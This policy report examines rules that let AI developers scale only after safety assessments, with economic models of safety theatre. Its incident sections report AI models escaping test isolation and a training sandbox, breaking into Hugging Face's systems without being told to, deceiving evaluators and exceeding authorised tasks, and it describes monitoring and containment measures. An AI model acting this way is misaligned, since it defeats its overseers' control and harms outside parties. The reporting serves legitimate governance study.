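# Rewarding safety performance with permission to scale, and the incentives this creates

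## What it means to make scaling depend on safety

Conditional permission is a rule that lets an AI developer scale further or faster only if an assessment finds its safety good enough. Scaling here means making AI systems more capable in any way, whether through more computing power, better methods, or handing more of the research over to the AI systems themselves. A government can impose such a rule by law, several companies can agree on one, or a single company can promise to follow one.

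Most safety rules let a firm that passes inspection carry on with what it was already doing. When scaling depends on safety, a firm that passes is allowed to do more of what worried people enough to want an inspection. If a developer badly wants to scale, this condition might be the strongest incentive for safety work that anyone can offer, but it might also give the developer a strong incentive to look safe whether or not it is.

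### Five questions about any such rule

Five things define a rule that makes scaling depend on safety: what the assessor measures, who the assessor is, what a good result allows, what a bad result forbids, and whether anyone can revoke permission to scale.

OpenAI answered most of these questions in an early version of its Preparedness Framework, which Holden Karnofsky summarised in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The framework covered four categories of risk, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and rated a model low, medium, high or critical in each. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with its safeguards counted. A model that scored high could be developed further but not released, and a critical score also stopped development. The framework was voluntary, and Karnofsky noted that policies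 of this type had little outside oversight.

"Safe" can mean that a model is too weak to do serious harm, or that it is strong enough but won't, and the two meanings require different tests. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, separated them in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). Capabilities evaluations test whether a model could do something if it tried, such as copy itself without human help, while safety evaluations test whether it would ever try. Hubinger thought that developers could do capabilities evaluations reliably with careful engineering, but that nobody yet knew how to do safety evaluations. Many rules therefore start from a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which the developer must do more, such as tighten security or provide a safety case. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a stated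 use or next step.

The assessor can be the developer itself, a private auditor or a state agency. Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and proposes AI policy, describes and opposes one version in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026). In this version, before deploying a model, a company must argue convincingly that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns.

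Depending on the rule, a bad safety result can bar a developer from selling the model, using it inside the company, training a larger one, or doing the research at all. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that delaying only training runs lets the developer keep improving its software. The unused improvements accumulate, and progress can come in a burst once the developer gets approval for its next run, so the delay sets the developer back much less than a full halt would.

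On withdrawing permission, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes that developers repeat their risk assessments whenever significant new information about a released model's abilities emerges, and change its safeguards accordingly. Without some provision like this, a developer only has to look safe on the day of the assessment.

### Gates, sliding permission and flat limits

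The simplest form of conditional permission is a gate, a point that a developer may not pass until it meets a stated safety condition. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposes tracking progress by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure means a stronger model. Developers would agree on a level of perplexity and commit not to go below it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of monitoring models through their written reasoning. Anthropic's chief science officer replied within a fortnight in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but warned that perplexity has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For instance,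 it does not reflect the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

Under sliding permission, the allowed speed or size rises continuously with the safety score. Leicht (2026) describes the aim in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* as going faster when security and resilience look adequate and slower when they don't. As an example of a formula, suppose a regulator scores labs from 0 to 100 and lets a lab's largest training run grow by 1% a year for each point. A lab on 60 may then grow its largest run by 60% a year, and each extra point adds one percentage point. Under a gate set at 60, a lab on 20 and a lab on 59 both get nothing, and a lab on 95 gets no more than a lab on 61. The gate therefore concentrates effort and disputes around the threshold, while the sliding rule rewards every point, including those gained only by improving the paperwork.

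A flat limit stays the same however well the developer scores on safety. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose such a limit on the share of a company's compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) that may go to research on making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by about a year. Part of the appeal of a flat limit is that it takes effect immediately. Westover compares waiting for a failed safety case to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes are weaker than expected.

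One clause can determine whether a rule is a gate or a flat limit. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that a company test each new model for a minimum period before using it internally. The post notes that this period could last a set number of days or until the company fulfils some condition. The first version (the post suggests starting at 10 days and perhaps rising to 90) is a flat limit, and the second is a gate. Lifland treats the distinction as a spectrum, with a "quasi-conditional" region in the middle where officials adjust the pace as they learn more, without having announced in advance what would lead them to change it.

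Fines and subsidies also differ from conditional permission, because they affect a lab's finances rather than how fast it is allowed to scale. Under a fine, a lab might owe $10 million each time one of its models breaks into an outsider's computers, but it could pay and keep scaling. With a subsidy, a government might cover half the salaries of a lab's safety researchers whether or not the lab ever trains a bigger model. For a company that thinks a six-month lead is worth billions, permission to move faster may well be a better motivator than money. However, it is also the only one of these rewards that adds risk each time it is granted.

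### Where the idea came from

The AI version of the idea dates from 2023. That year, Anderljung and colleagues suggested that governments might license the deployment of the most capable models, and potentially their development, with decisions about whether and how to release a model based on risk assessments. Companies acted before governments did. On September 19, Anthropic (2023) put into effect version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public commitment covering only catastrophic risks, such as thousands of deaths directly caused by an AI model.

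A week later, METR published a general definition of such policies in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests models for dangerous abilities and had been consulting with several parties on these policies. It defined an RSP as a statement of what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling until the protections improve. A good policy needed limits, protections, evaluation, a planned response and some form of accountability. METR's example was a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. If the developer could not reliably stop users from getting that help, it should not deploy the model, even internally. If it could not protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from thieves, it should not develop further models with that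 ability until it could.

METR also saw a risk that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones moved as fast as they could, so it included an escape clause. In some scenarios, a developer might continue scaling if it judged its rivals' scaling unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other remedies, provided that it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

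In his essay, which followed in October 2023, Hubinger disclosed that he had helped draft Anthropic's policy. He called the central idea "evaluation-gated scaling" and addressed it to people campaigning for a pause in AI development. He argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, so they might as well write that condition into the policy. He added that this would be more politically feasible because the strictest terms would apply only to future models, and both labs and governments give up future value more readily than present value.

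Some readers replied sharply in the comments. One complained that the actual policies were vague on the most important points and amounted to "please let us keep scaling". Another wanted "scaling" removed from the name, arguing that a "responsible fishing policy" strongly implies that the fishing will continue.

Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the 2023 definition, generalised it the next year as the if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, delaying deployment or development if necessary. Its appeal was that people who disagreed about AI could still accept it. Those who expected dangerous capabilities soon would expect real safeguards soon, while those who expected them late or never would expect to do little beyond some testing. By September 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed frameworks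 of this type, and sixteen companies had said they intended to have one. Karnofsky did not think voluntary commitments would hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run, and saw them as prototypes for regulation.

All of this is now out of date. Anthropic (2026) restructured its policy in February, after finding that its preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous" in practice than it had anticipated. According to elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Hubinger has recently argued for blocking the internal use of new models, mostly as part of a regime built on risk assessments.

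### Two predictions

Supporters predict that the reward will lead commercially ambitious developers to invest more in safety work. Anthropic wrote in 2023, in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, that the system gives it a direct incentive "to solve the necessary safety issues as a way to unlock further scaling". Karnofsky argued that if developers can build and sell powerful models only with strong mitigations, the whole industry will compete on mitigations in a "race to the top". In Hubinger's optimistic scenario, labs eventually reach models that might be capable of seizing control from people, and the rule blocks them from going further until they can show that they understand what is going on inside those models. The labs then move resources from scaling to interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

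Critics predict that the reward will produce safety theatre, effort that raises the assessed safety of a system without lowering its risk. Westover expects realistic attempts at safety-case rules to end in "safetywashing or regulatory capture", with companies carrying on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith, because nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. The verdict will therefore rest on judgement without a principled basis, made under heavy pressure to let progress continue.

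A more objective measure helps somewhat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call Pachocki's perplexity measure gameable, but less so than a promise to write a viable safety case. How much less is disputed. In the comments on Davidmanheim's (2026) post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Zach Stein-Perlman says it is surely easy to worsen a model's perplexity while barely hurting the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible measures would be even easier to game.

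Drawing on the economics of technology races, critics also worry that the permission will become one more prize to race for. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues in which the value of arriving first can weaken incentives for safety. A permission that lets its first holder pull ahead would have this kind of value. But in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose how fast to develop, and find that racing persists when the risk of disaster is low, is ruled out when the risk is high, and may or may not persist in between. However, safety knowledge in their model advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do, so neither firm can earn the right to go faster by doing safety work, which is the mechanism supporters are counting on.

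Both camps assume that developers will badly want permission to scale, but they disagree about the easiest way to get it. The supporters are probably right if it is easier to earn a good result through real safety work than through presentation, lobbying or a clever choice of tests. If presentation is easier, ambitious developers will put their effort there instead.

This approach is only a few years old in AI, but three older systems have much longer records. Staged driving licences lift restrictions from new drivers step by step, in some places sooner for those who take a course. Because crashes are easy to count, researchers can check whether the drivers who earned early freedom were safer. Accelerated drug approval lets a company sell a medicine on early signs that it works and finish the proof afterwards, so its long record shows how hard firms work on evidence once they already have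 permission. Bank supervisors have spent decades rating institutions that know far more about their own risks than any examiner does, and a poor rating can hinder a merger or the opening of a new branch.

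## The rules AI developers work under, and what happened when they applied

By December 2026, the leading American AI developers worked under safety policies they had written themselves, and the federal government had begun to examine their models before release. Six companies had also signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Stricter rules were still only proposals, some of them from OpenAI.

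### Company policies

The companies' own policies are the oldest of these rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares early versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each company named conditions under which it would halt development and deployment because its safeguards could not manage the risks. The companies would typically test models during training and both before and after deployment. They would try to draw out everything a model could do, since a less thorough test makes a dangerous model look weak. They promised only to explore options for outside oversight, and all of them kept the right to update their policies.

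OpenAI's current policy, the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, deals with "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It now rates dangerous abilities as High or Critical. Before releasing a model with a High ability, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. For a Critical ability, it needs such safeguards during development too. The early version's scores took safeguards into account, but the current rating describes only what the model can do, and permission depends on a separate judgement that the safeguards are good enough.

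Company insiders mostly make that kind of judgement, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a board committee. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds, and when a model reaches one, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan. Anthropic sent high-risk cases to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

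Anthropic's policy has changed most since then. Under the February 2026 version, the company publishes a list of safety goals and regular reports on the overall risk from its models, and outside reviewers examine some of the reports. It no longer promises to stop on its own whenever its safeguards fall short.

New laws have added paperwork to these policies without replacing them. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how it meets its duties under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice, and kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. The new framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but it covers internally used models only "in some cases", where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. This leaves a gap if a company does much of its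 scaling by using unreleased models for its own research.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a safety check much earlier in a model's development. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results. OpenAI aspires to make these documents safety cases, but new behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

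The fullest account of the procedure comes from a Chinese financial news site, in an article by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The training team first writes a case covering three subjects:

- **Alignment training.** AI agents look for faulty training tasks, in which a model could earn a high score by cheating, and repair them. The team also tracks whether the model recognises that it is in a test and adjusts its behaviour.
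- **Containment.** The team puts several layers of security around the environment where the model runs, and keeps records of the model's actions that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** Each high-priority alert comes with a deadline. If nobody acknowledges the alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the case, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent report that the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, later undermines the case, OpenAI should be ready to pause every affected run.

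The individual veto matters because most of these leaders have reasons to want the run to proceed. In a majority vote, the research side could outvote the head of safety, but under this rule any one leader can stop the run. But they all still work for OpenAI, and a leader who uses the veto often may lose their job.

OpenAI also wants the senior people in charge of a run to answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. This extends the reward from the company to individual managers, who could earn a good review by making the run safer or by writing a more persuasive case. The dissent report is the main defence against managers who only make the case more persuasive, and how well it works depends on the dissenter's access and willingness to annoy colleagues. OpenAI was still implementing these recommendations when it published them.

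### Proposals for shared limits

A company that restricts only itself may lose ground to rivals, so in November OpenAI's leaders moved from rules for one company to rules for all developers. On November 22, Pachocki proposed "common limits", a level of perplexity that no developer would pass until people could monitor models well enough. He published OpenAI's figures with the proposal, although this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

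The reception was fairly warm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who called perplexity a natural measure to build limits around. But he points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, because most of OpenAI's progress over that period came from later stages of training. A common limit set in 2023 at slightly better than GPT-4's score would therefore have held back very little of that progress.

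Eight days after Pachocki's post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, set out two principles, which Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Under the first, which resembles sliding permission, limits on how capable superintelligence can be relative to people may loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Under the second, which is a gate, a developer should have to show that it has enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

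Because the limit is set relative to people, a developer could argue for a higher limit if its own AI tools make people more capable, even if nobody has learned anything new about controlling the models.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman say competition helps progress and protects against concentrated power, so they are not asking for a single cautious monopoly. They want shared rules so that cautious labs do not fall behind. But they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rule. Without those details, developers cannot yet earn permission to scale.

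The AI Futures Project has offered a more complete design. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *How to pace the US frontier* with four options, worked out in "the better part of a week". The simplest is a temporary pause. Under the most ambitious, outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company and the government would cap it, for example at less than a 1% existential risk per month.

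Such a risk cap would reward safer choices that a compute limit would not. Suppose companies could switch to a training method that needed ten times as much computing power but produced safer models. They would lose most of their progress by switching under a compute limit, whereas under a risk cap the switch would lower each company's estimated risk and so leave room for other work. A company with a strong safety case could also advance sooner, which would give researchers more time to use capable AI for safety work.

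A company that ran a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe every month would have about an 11% chance of causing one within a year. If five companies each ran that risk, and their risks were independent, the combined chance would be about 5% a month and 45% a year. Lifland and his co-authors gave 1% only as an illustration, but because risk accumulates across companies, a government would probably need to cap the total and divide it among them. Companies might then fight over their shares, since a larger allowance for one would leave less for the others.

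Assessors would also have to distinguish a 0.9% risk from a 1.1% risk of an event that has never happened. Lifland and colleagues consider the scheme ideal if a government could implement it well, but concede that risk assessment is subjective, which makes the rule more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. They would start with simpler limits.

### The federal government's role

The US government adopted something like conditional permission without passing a law. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.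 *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that the country now has a licensing system in practice.

This system has the strongest revocation power of any rule in use, but developers cannot see the standard it applies. In early November the administration was refusing to release information on the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Secrecy makes it harder to prepare a model just for the test, but it also makes it harder to know which safety work would earn approval, so a company may find good relations with officials a safer investment than safety work. Because the system controls only release, a developer can keep training larger models while it waits.

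The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. Six companies signed it, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal) lists its four layers as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, and mentions scope for later federal legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A "morally binding" promise puts some pressure on a company that fails an audit, but the company does not lose any legal permission to scale. The Accord could still serve as a starting point. Altman cited its commitment to common standards when he asked other labs to discuss limits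 on perplexity.

Set against the five questions, the rules and proposals differ most in who assesses and in whether anyone can take permission back.

| Rule or proposal | What the assessor measures | Who assesses | What a good result allows | What a bad result forbids | Whether anyone can revoke permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them | OpenAI | Release; for Critical abilities, also development | The same | OpenAI |
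| Google DeepMind's framework | Whether a model has reached an alert threshold | Google's internal councils | Work under an approved plan | Whatever the plan rules out | Google |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Overall risk from its models | Anthropic, with some outside review | Development as planned | Nothing automatically | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | The safety case for a training run | Senior leaders, each with a veto | Starting or continuing the run | That run | Yes, after an unanswered alert or a new flaw |
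| Common limits and the two principles | Perplexity, monitoring and safeguards | Not yet decided | Stronger models | Models beyond the limit | Not yet decided |
| AI Futures Project's risk cap | Estimated risk of catastrophe | Outside assessors | Any work below the cap | Work that breaks the cap | Yes, if the estimate rises |
| US pre-release access | Unpublished | Federal government | Release | Release | Yes, through export controls |
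| White House Accord | Controls and monitoring | Companies, auditors and boards | Nothing extra | Nothing by law | No |

### When companies delayed or changed a model

Anthropic was the first developer to act on a threshold it had set itself. Its policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and in May 2025 it applied the third level to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it added the safeguards as a precaution. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as clearly as it had for earlier models.

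Anthropic then added classifiers, separate AI systems that watch conversations and block dangerous help with such weapons. It also added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. The deadline probably helped, since the policy barred Anthropic from launching the model until the safeguards were ready. OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology.

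These cases only partly support the optimists. Anthropic itself judged that the safeguards were necessary and that they were sufficient. The safeguards also reduced the model's capability only slightly, because the classifiers targeted a narrow range of requests that few paying customers make. A harder test would be a case where the company did not know how to build the safeguard, or where the safeguard made the model much less useful.

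In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke through the controls that isolated them during internal cybersecurity tests, for which some safeguards had been deliberately reduced. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Around the same time, OpenAI found early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI responded to both developments in August with *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which set out plans to secure its research environments, monitor more of its models' written reasoning and do more alignment research.

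The August measures did not prevent another escape. In September an AI agent got out of a training sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) attributes the pause more broadly to a growing number of reports that AI agents were gaining access to sensitive areas and behaving unexpectedly. OpenAI announced the pause on the same day as its guidelines for training runs.

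That timing makes the pause weak evidence for conditional permission. OpenAI stopped after an accident and published the rule for future runs alongside the announcement, so it was not waiting to meet a condition it had set beforehand. It also had other reasons to stop. Its models had already broken into another company's systems, another break-in could have brought lawsuits or government action, and the White House signing was a day away.

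OpenAI says it did some of the promised work. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for each stage from research to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training now takes place without an internet connection, and that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. These measures address how the agent escaped but do less about why a model would try to escape. An outsider could in principle test them, which is not true of many safety cases.

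Altman and Brockman later wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". This is plausible, but they gave no figure, and they had a reason to stress it because they used it to argue for binding their rivals too.

GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of a safety result changing what a company released. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. Reuters reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. Reuters also cites The Wall Street Journal's report of more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI cancelled the launch and released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

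In this case, OpenAI held back a model that failed an existing standard, but it may have lost fewer sales than it seems. Companies do not want to buy an agent that deceives them and goes beyond its instructions, so OpenAI might have held the model back even without a safety policy. It would be stronger evidence of a policy's effect if a developer shelved a model that customers wanted, such as one that behaved perfectly in ordinary use but that nobody could show to be safe.

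GPT-6.2 Astra also shows how much now depends on judging the safeguards. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, and that this supported OpenAI's Critical rating for them. The institute ran these tests with the models' safeguards off. The results therefore confirm that OpenAI was right to demand more protection, but they don't show whether the protection was enough for release, which OpenAI decided itself.

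### When companies changed the rule

About a week before Anthropic announced the safeguards for its third safety level, it narrowed the security standard it would have to meet. The old standard covered theft of the model weights by employees with access to the systems that process them. The revised standard excluded sophisticated insiders and focused on criminal groups and other outside attackers who do not work for a state. Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that a company should not quietly weaken a standard at the last minute in order to meet it.

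Outsiders can't easily tell whether this was gaming. Insider theft is very difficult to prevent, and a company might reasonably conclude that it had set the original bar too high for that level. But it reached this conclusion just when the bar was about to constrain it. If a developer can edit the condition it has to meet, editing it will sometimes be the easiest way to comply.

Other changes were possible without any edit, because the companies had written exceptions for competition into their policies. The idea goes back to METR's escape clause of 2023. In 2025 the three leading policies contained these versions:

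- Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.
- OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.
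- Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

The companies argue that one cautious lab cannot make the world safe by stopping while a reckless one carries on. If the danger already exists, a second source of it may add little risk. But a second dangerous model gives criminals another system to try and thieves another set of weights to steal, so the added risk is rarely zero. A company that wants to launch a model is also poorly placed to judge that risk fairly.

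These clauses also weaken the incentive to build safeguards. A developer works hardest on a safeguard when it knows it cannot scale without it. If a rival's carelessness can excuse the developer from that requirement, it gains less by finishing the work, and the least careful company has some influence over everyone's standard. OpenAI's version limits the damage by requiring safeguards stronger than the rival's, but these could still be much weaker than OpenAI originally promised.

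Anthropic went further in February 2026 and withdrew the promise behind its old policy, that it would not train more capable models without adequate safeguards ready. Its reasons included competition and the ambiguity of its preset capability levels. In *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Jared Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. According to the article, Anthropic would now delay development if its leaders believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

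Critics saw the most safety-minded company abandoning its central commitment once that commitment began to constrain it. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, took the change as evidence that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He worried that without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually, with no single moment that triggered a warning. Anthropic's defenders can reply that a vague threshold never gave a clear warning, and that regular public reports show more of the company's reasoning than a pass-or-fail result did.

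The reports may well make Anthropic more honest about risk, but they do less to reward safety work, because a disappointing report no longer stops anything by itself. The new condition for a delay is also easy to escape in a close race, because a company can sincerely believe it is not in the lead.

Nine months later Anthropic delayed a training run anyway. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would start pretraining its next model in January rather than November, a delay of at least six weeks. His main reasons were to improve the security of the model's weights and "the quality of its alignment" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). He said that no particular security incident had prompted the decision. He also introduced a short waiting period before new models could help build their successors.

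Anthropic's original policy was supposed to force a delay like this one. The company delayed voluntarily, which is evidence that a developer can slow down without a binding gate. But Anthropic chose when the delay would begin, how long it would last and how much improvement would be enough, and its rivals had no obligation to wait.

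## How a developer chooses between real safety work and a good score

A developer that wants permission to scale can make its systems safer or just raise their safety scores. Economists studied this kind of choice among teachers, builders and factory workers long before AI companies faced it.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. One teacher in South Carolina had already given her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating. In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides a single pool of attention among tasks, so any attention that a reward draws to the measured task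 is taken from the unmeasured ones.

Sometimes it is therefore best to offer no reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a homeowner who hires a builder. The homeowner can check whether the job finishes on time but can't measure how much care the builder takes, and without care the job is worthless. The builder is happy to do a certain amount of work for a fixed price, and will divide it between speed and care as the homeowner asks. If the contract adds a bonus for finishing on time, the builder puts all their effort into speed, so the homeowner does better to pay only the fixed price.

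Real workers respond in the same direction, though not always so strongly. For *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) offered Chinese factory workers a bonus for quantity and secretly hired inspectors to check the quality of what they made. A 2013 version of the paper reports that workers on a flat wage produced much more, but the quality of their work fell sharply. Workers whose normal pay already depended on output produced only slightly more, and their quality did not change. The damage from a new reward thus depends on the incentives people already have.

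### A worked example

AI developers have more reason than the builder to care about the parts of safety that nobody measures, because a disaster would hurt them too. An example with invented numbers shows how far this incentive protects against safety theatre.

Suppose a developer can do real safety work or score-only work, which raises its safety score and achieves nothing else. Each unit of real work adds one point to the score. Let V be the value to the developer of the extra permission to scale that one point brings. Let L be the value to the developer of the harm that a unit of real work prevents, such as lawsuits and lost customers. A unit of real work is then worth V + L to the developer. A unit of score-only work adds g points, so it is worth gV.

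Total effort e reduces the developer's payoff by e²/2, so one more unit reduces it by about e. The developer keeps working until that reduction equals what the unit earns. Both kinds of work draw on the same pool of effort, so the developer puts all of it into whichever earns more. The developer chooses score-only work when gV exceeds V + L, or equivalently when V exceeds L/(g − 1).

With L = 2 and g = 1.5, the developer switches from real work to score-only work at V = 4. Without any reward, it does 2 units of real work out of self-interest. At V = 3, a unit of real work earns 5 and a unit of score-only work earns 4.5, so it does 5 units of real work, more than twice as much. At V = 5, the figures are 7 and 7.5, so it does 7.5 units of score-only work and no real work.

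The assessor would probably not notice. As the reward V rises from 3 to 5, the developer's score rises from 5 to 11.25. A regulator who looked only at scores would conclude that raising the reward had worked very well.

The collapse is abrupt because the two kinds of work draw on the same effort. Suppose instead that their costs are separate, with r units of real work costing r²/2 and s units of score-only work costing s²/2. The developer then does V + L units of real work and gV units of score-only work, and a larger reward raises both.

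| Reward per point (V) | Shared effort: real work | Shared effort: score-only work | Shared effort: score | Separate costs: real work | Separate costs: score-only work | Separate costs: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 11.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 7.5 | 11.25 | 7 | 7.5 | 18.25 |

AI companies probably fall somewhere between the two cases. A lab can hire lawyers, writers and lobbyists to improve its safety case without taking anyone away from safety research. But it has few senior researchers and limited computing power, and a researcher who spends a month tuning a model for a known test can't spend that month finding out why the model misbehaves. Safety research and work on the score are likely to compete most just before a deadline, when the same few people have to fix the model and write its safety case.

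Even with separate costs, the score becomes a worse guide to real safety work as the reward grows. Real work accounts for the whole score at V = 0, about 43% of it at V = 3 and 38% at V = 5. Frankel and Kartik (2019) study this problem more generally in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* and find that data become less informative when decisions depend on them more strongly. They advise decision-makers to commit in advance to relying on the data less than they otherwise would. A regulator would find that commitment hard to keep because, after seeing a high score, it would be strongly tempted to act on the score fully.

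### Making real work the cheaper route

By choosing what to measure, the assessor can also change which activities are rewarded. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) works out when this is possible. In its main example, a teacher grades a student on an exam and on homework. Studying improves both grades, cheating improves only the exam grade, and copying answers from the internet improves only the homework grade.

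Suppose an hour of study adds 2 marks to both a student's exam and their homework, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the exam alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework alone. Cheating and copying each raise one mark faster than studying does, but matching an hour of study on both marks takes 40 minutes of each, or 80 minutes in all. If the overall grade is a weighted sum of the two marks, the teacher can therefore make studying the best choice by having the exam count for between one third and two thirds of the grade. If the exam counts for 80%, cheating raises the grade faster than studying.

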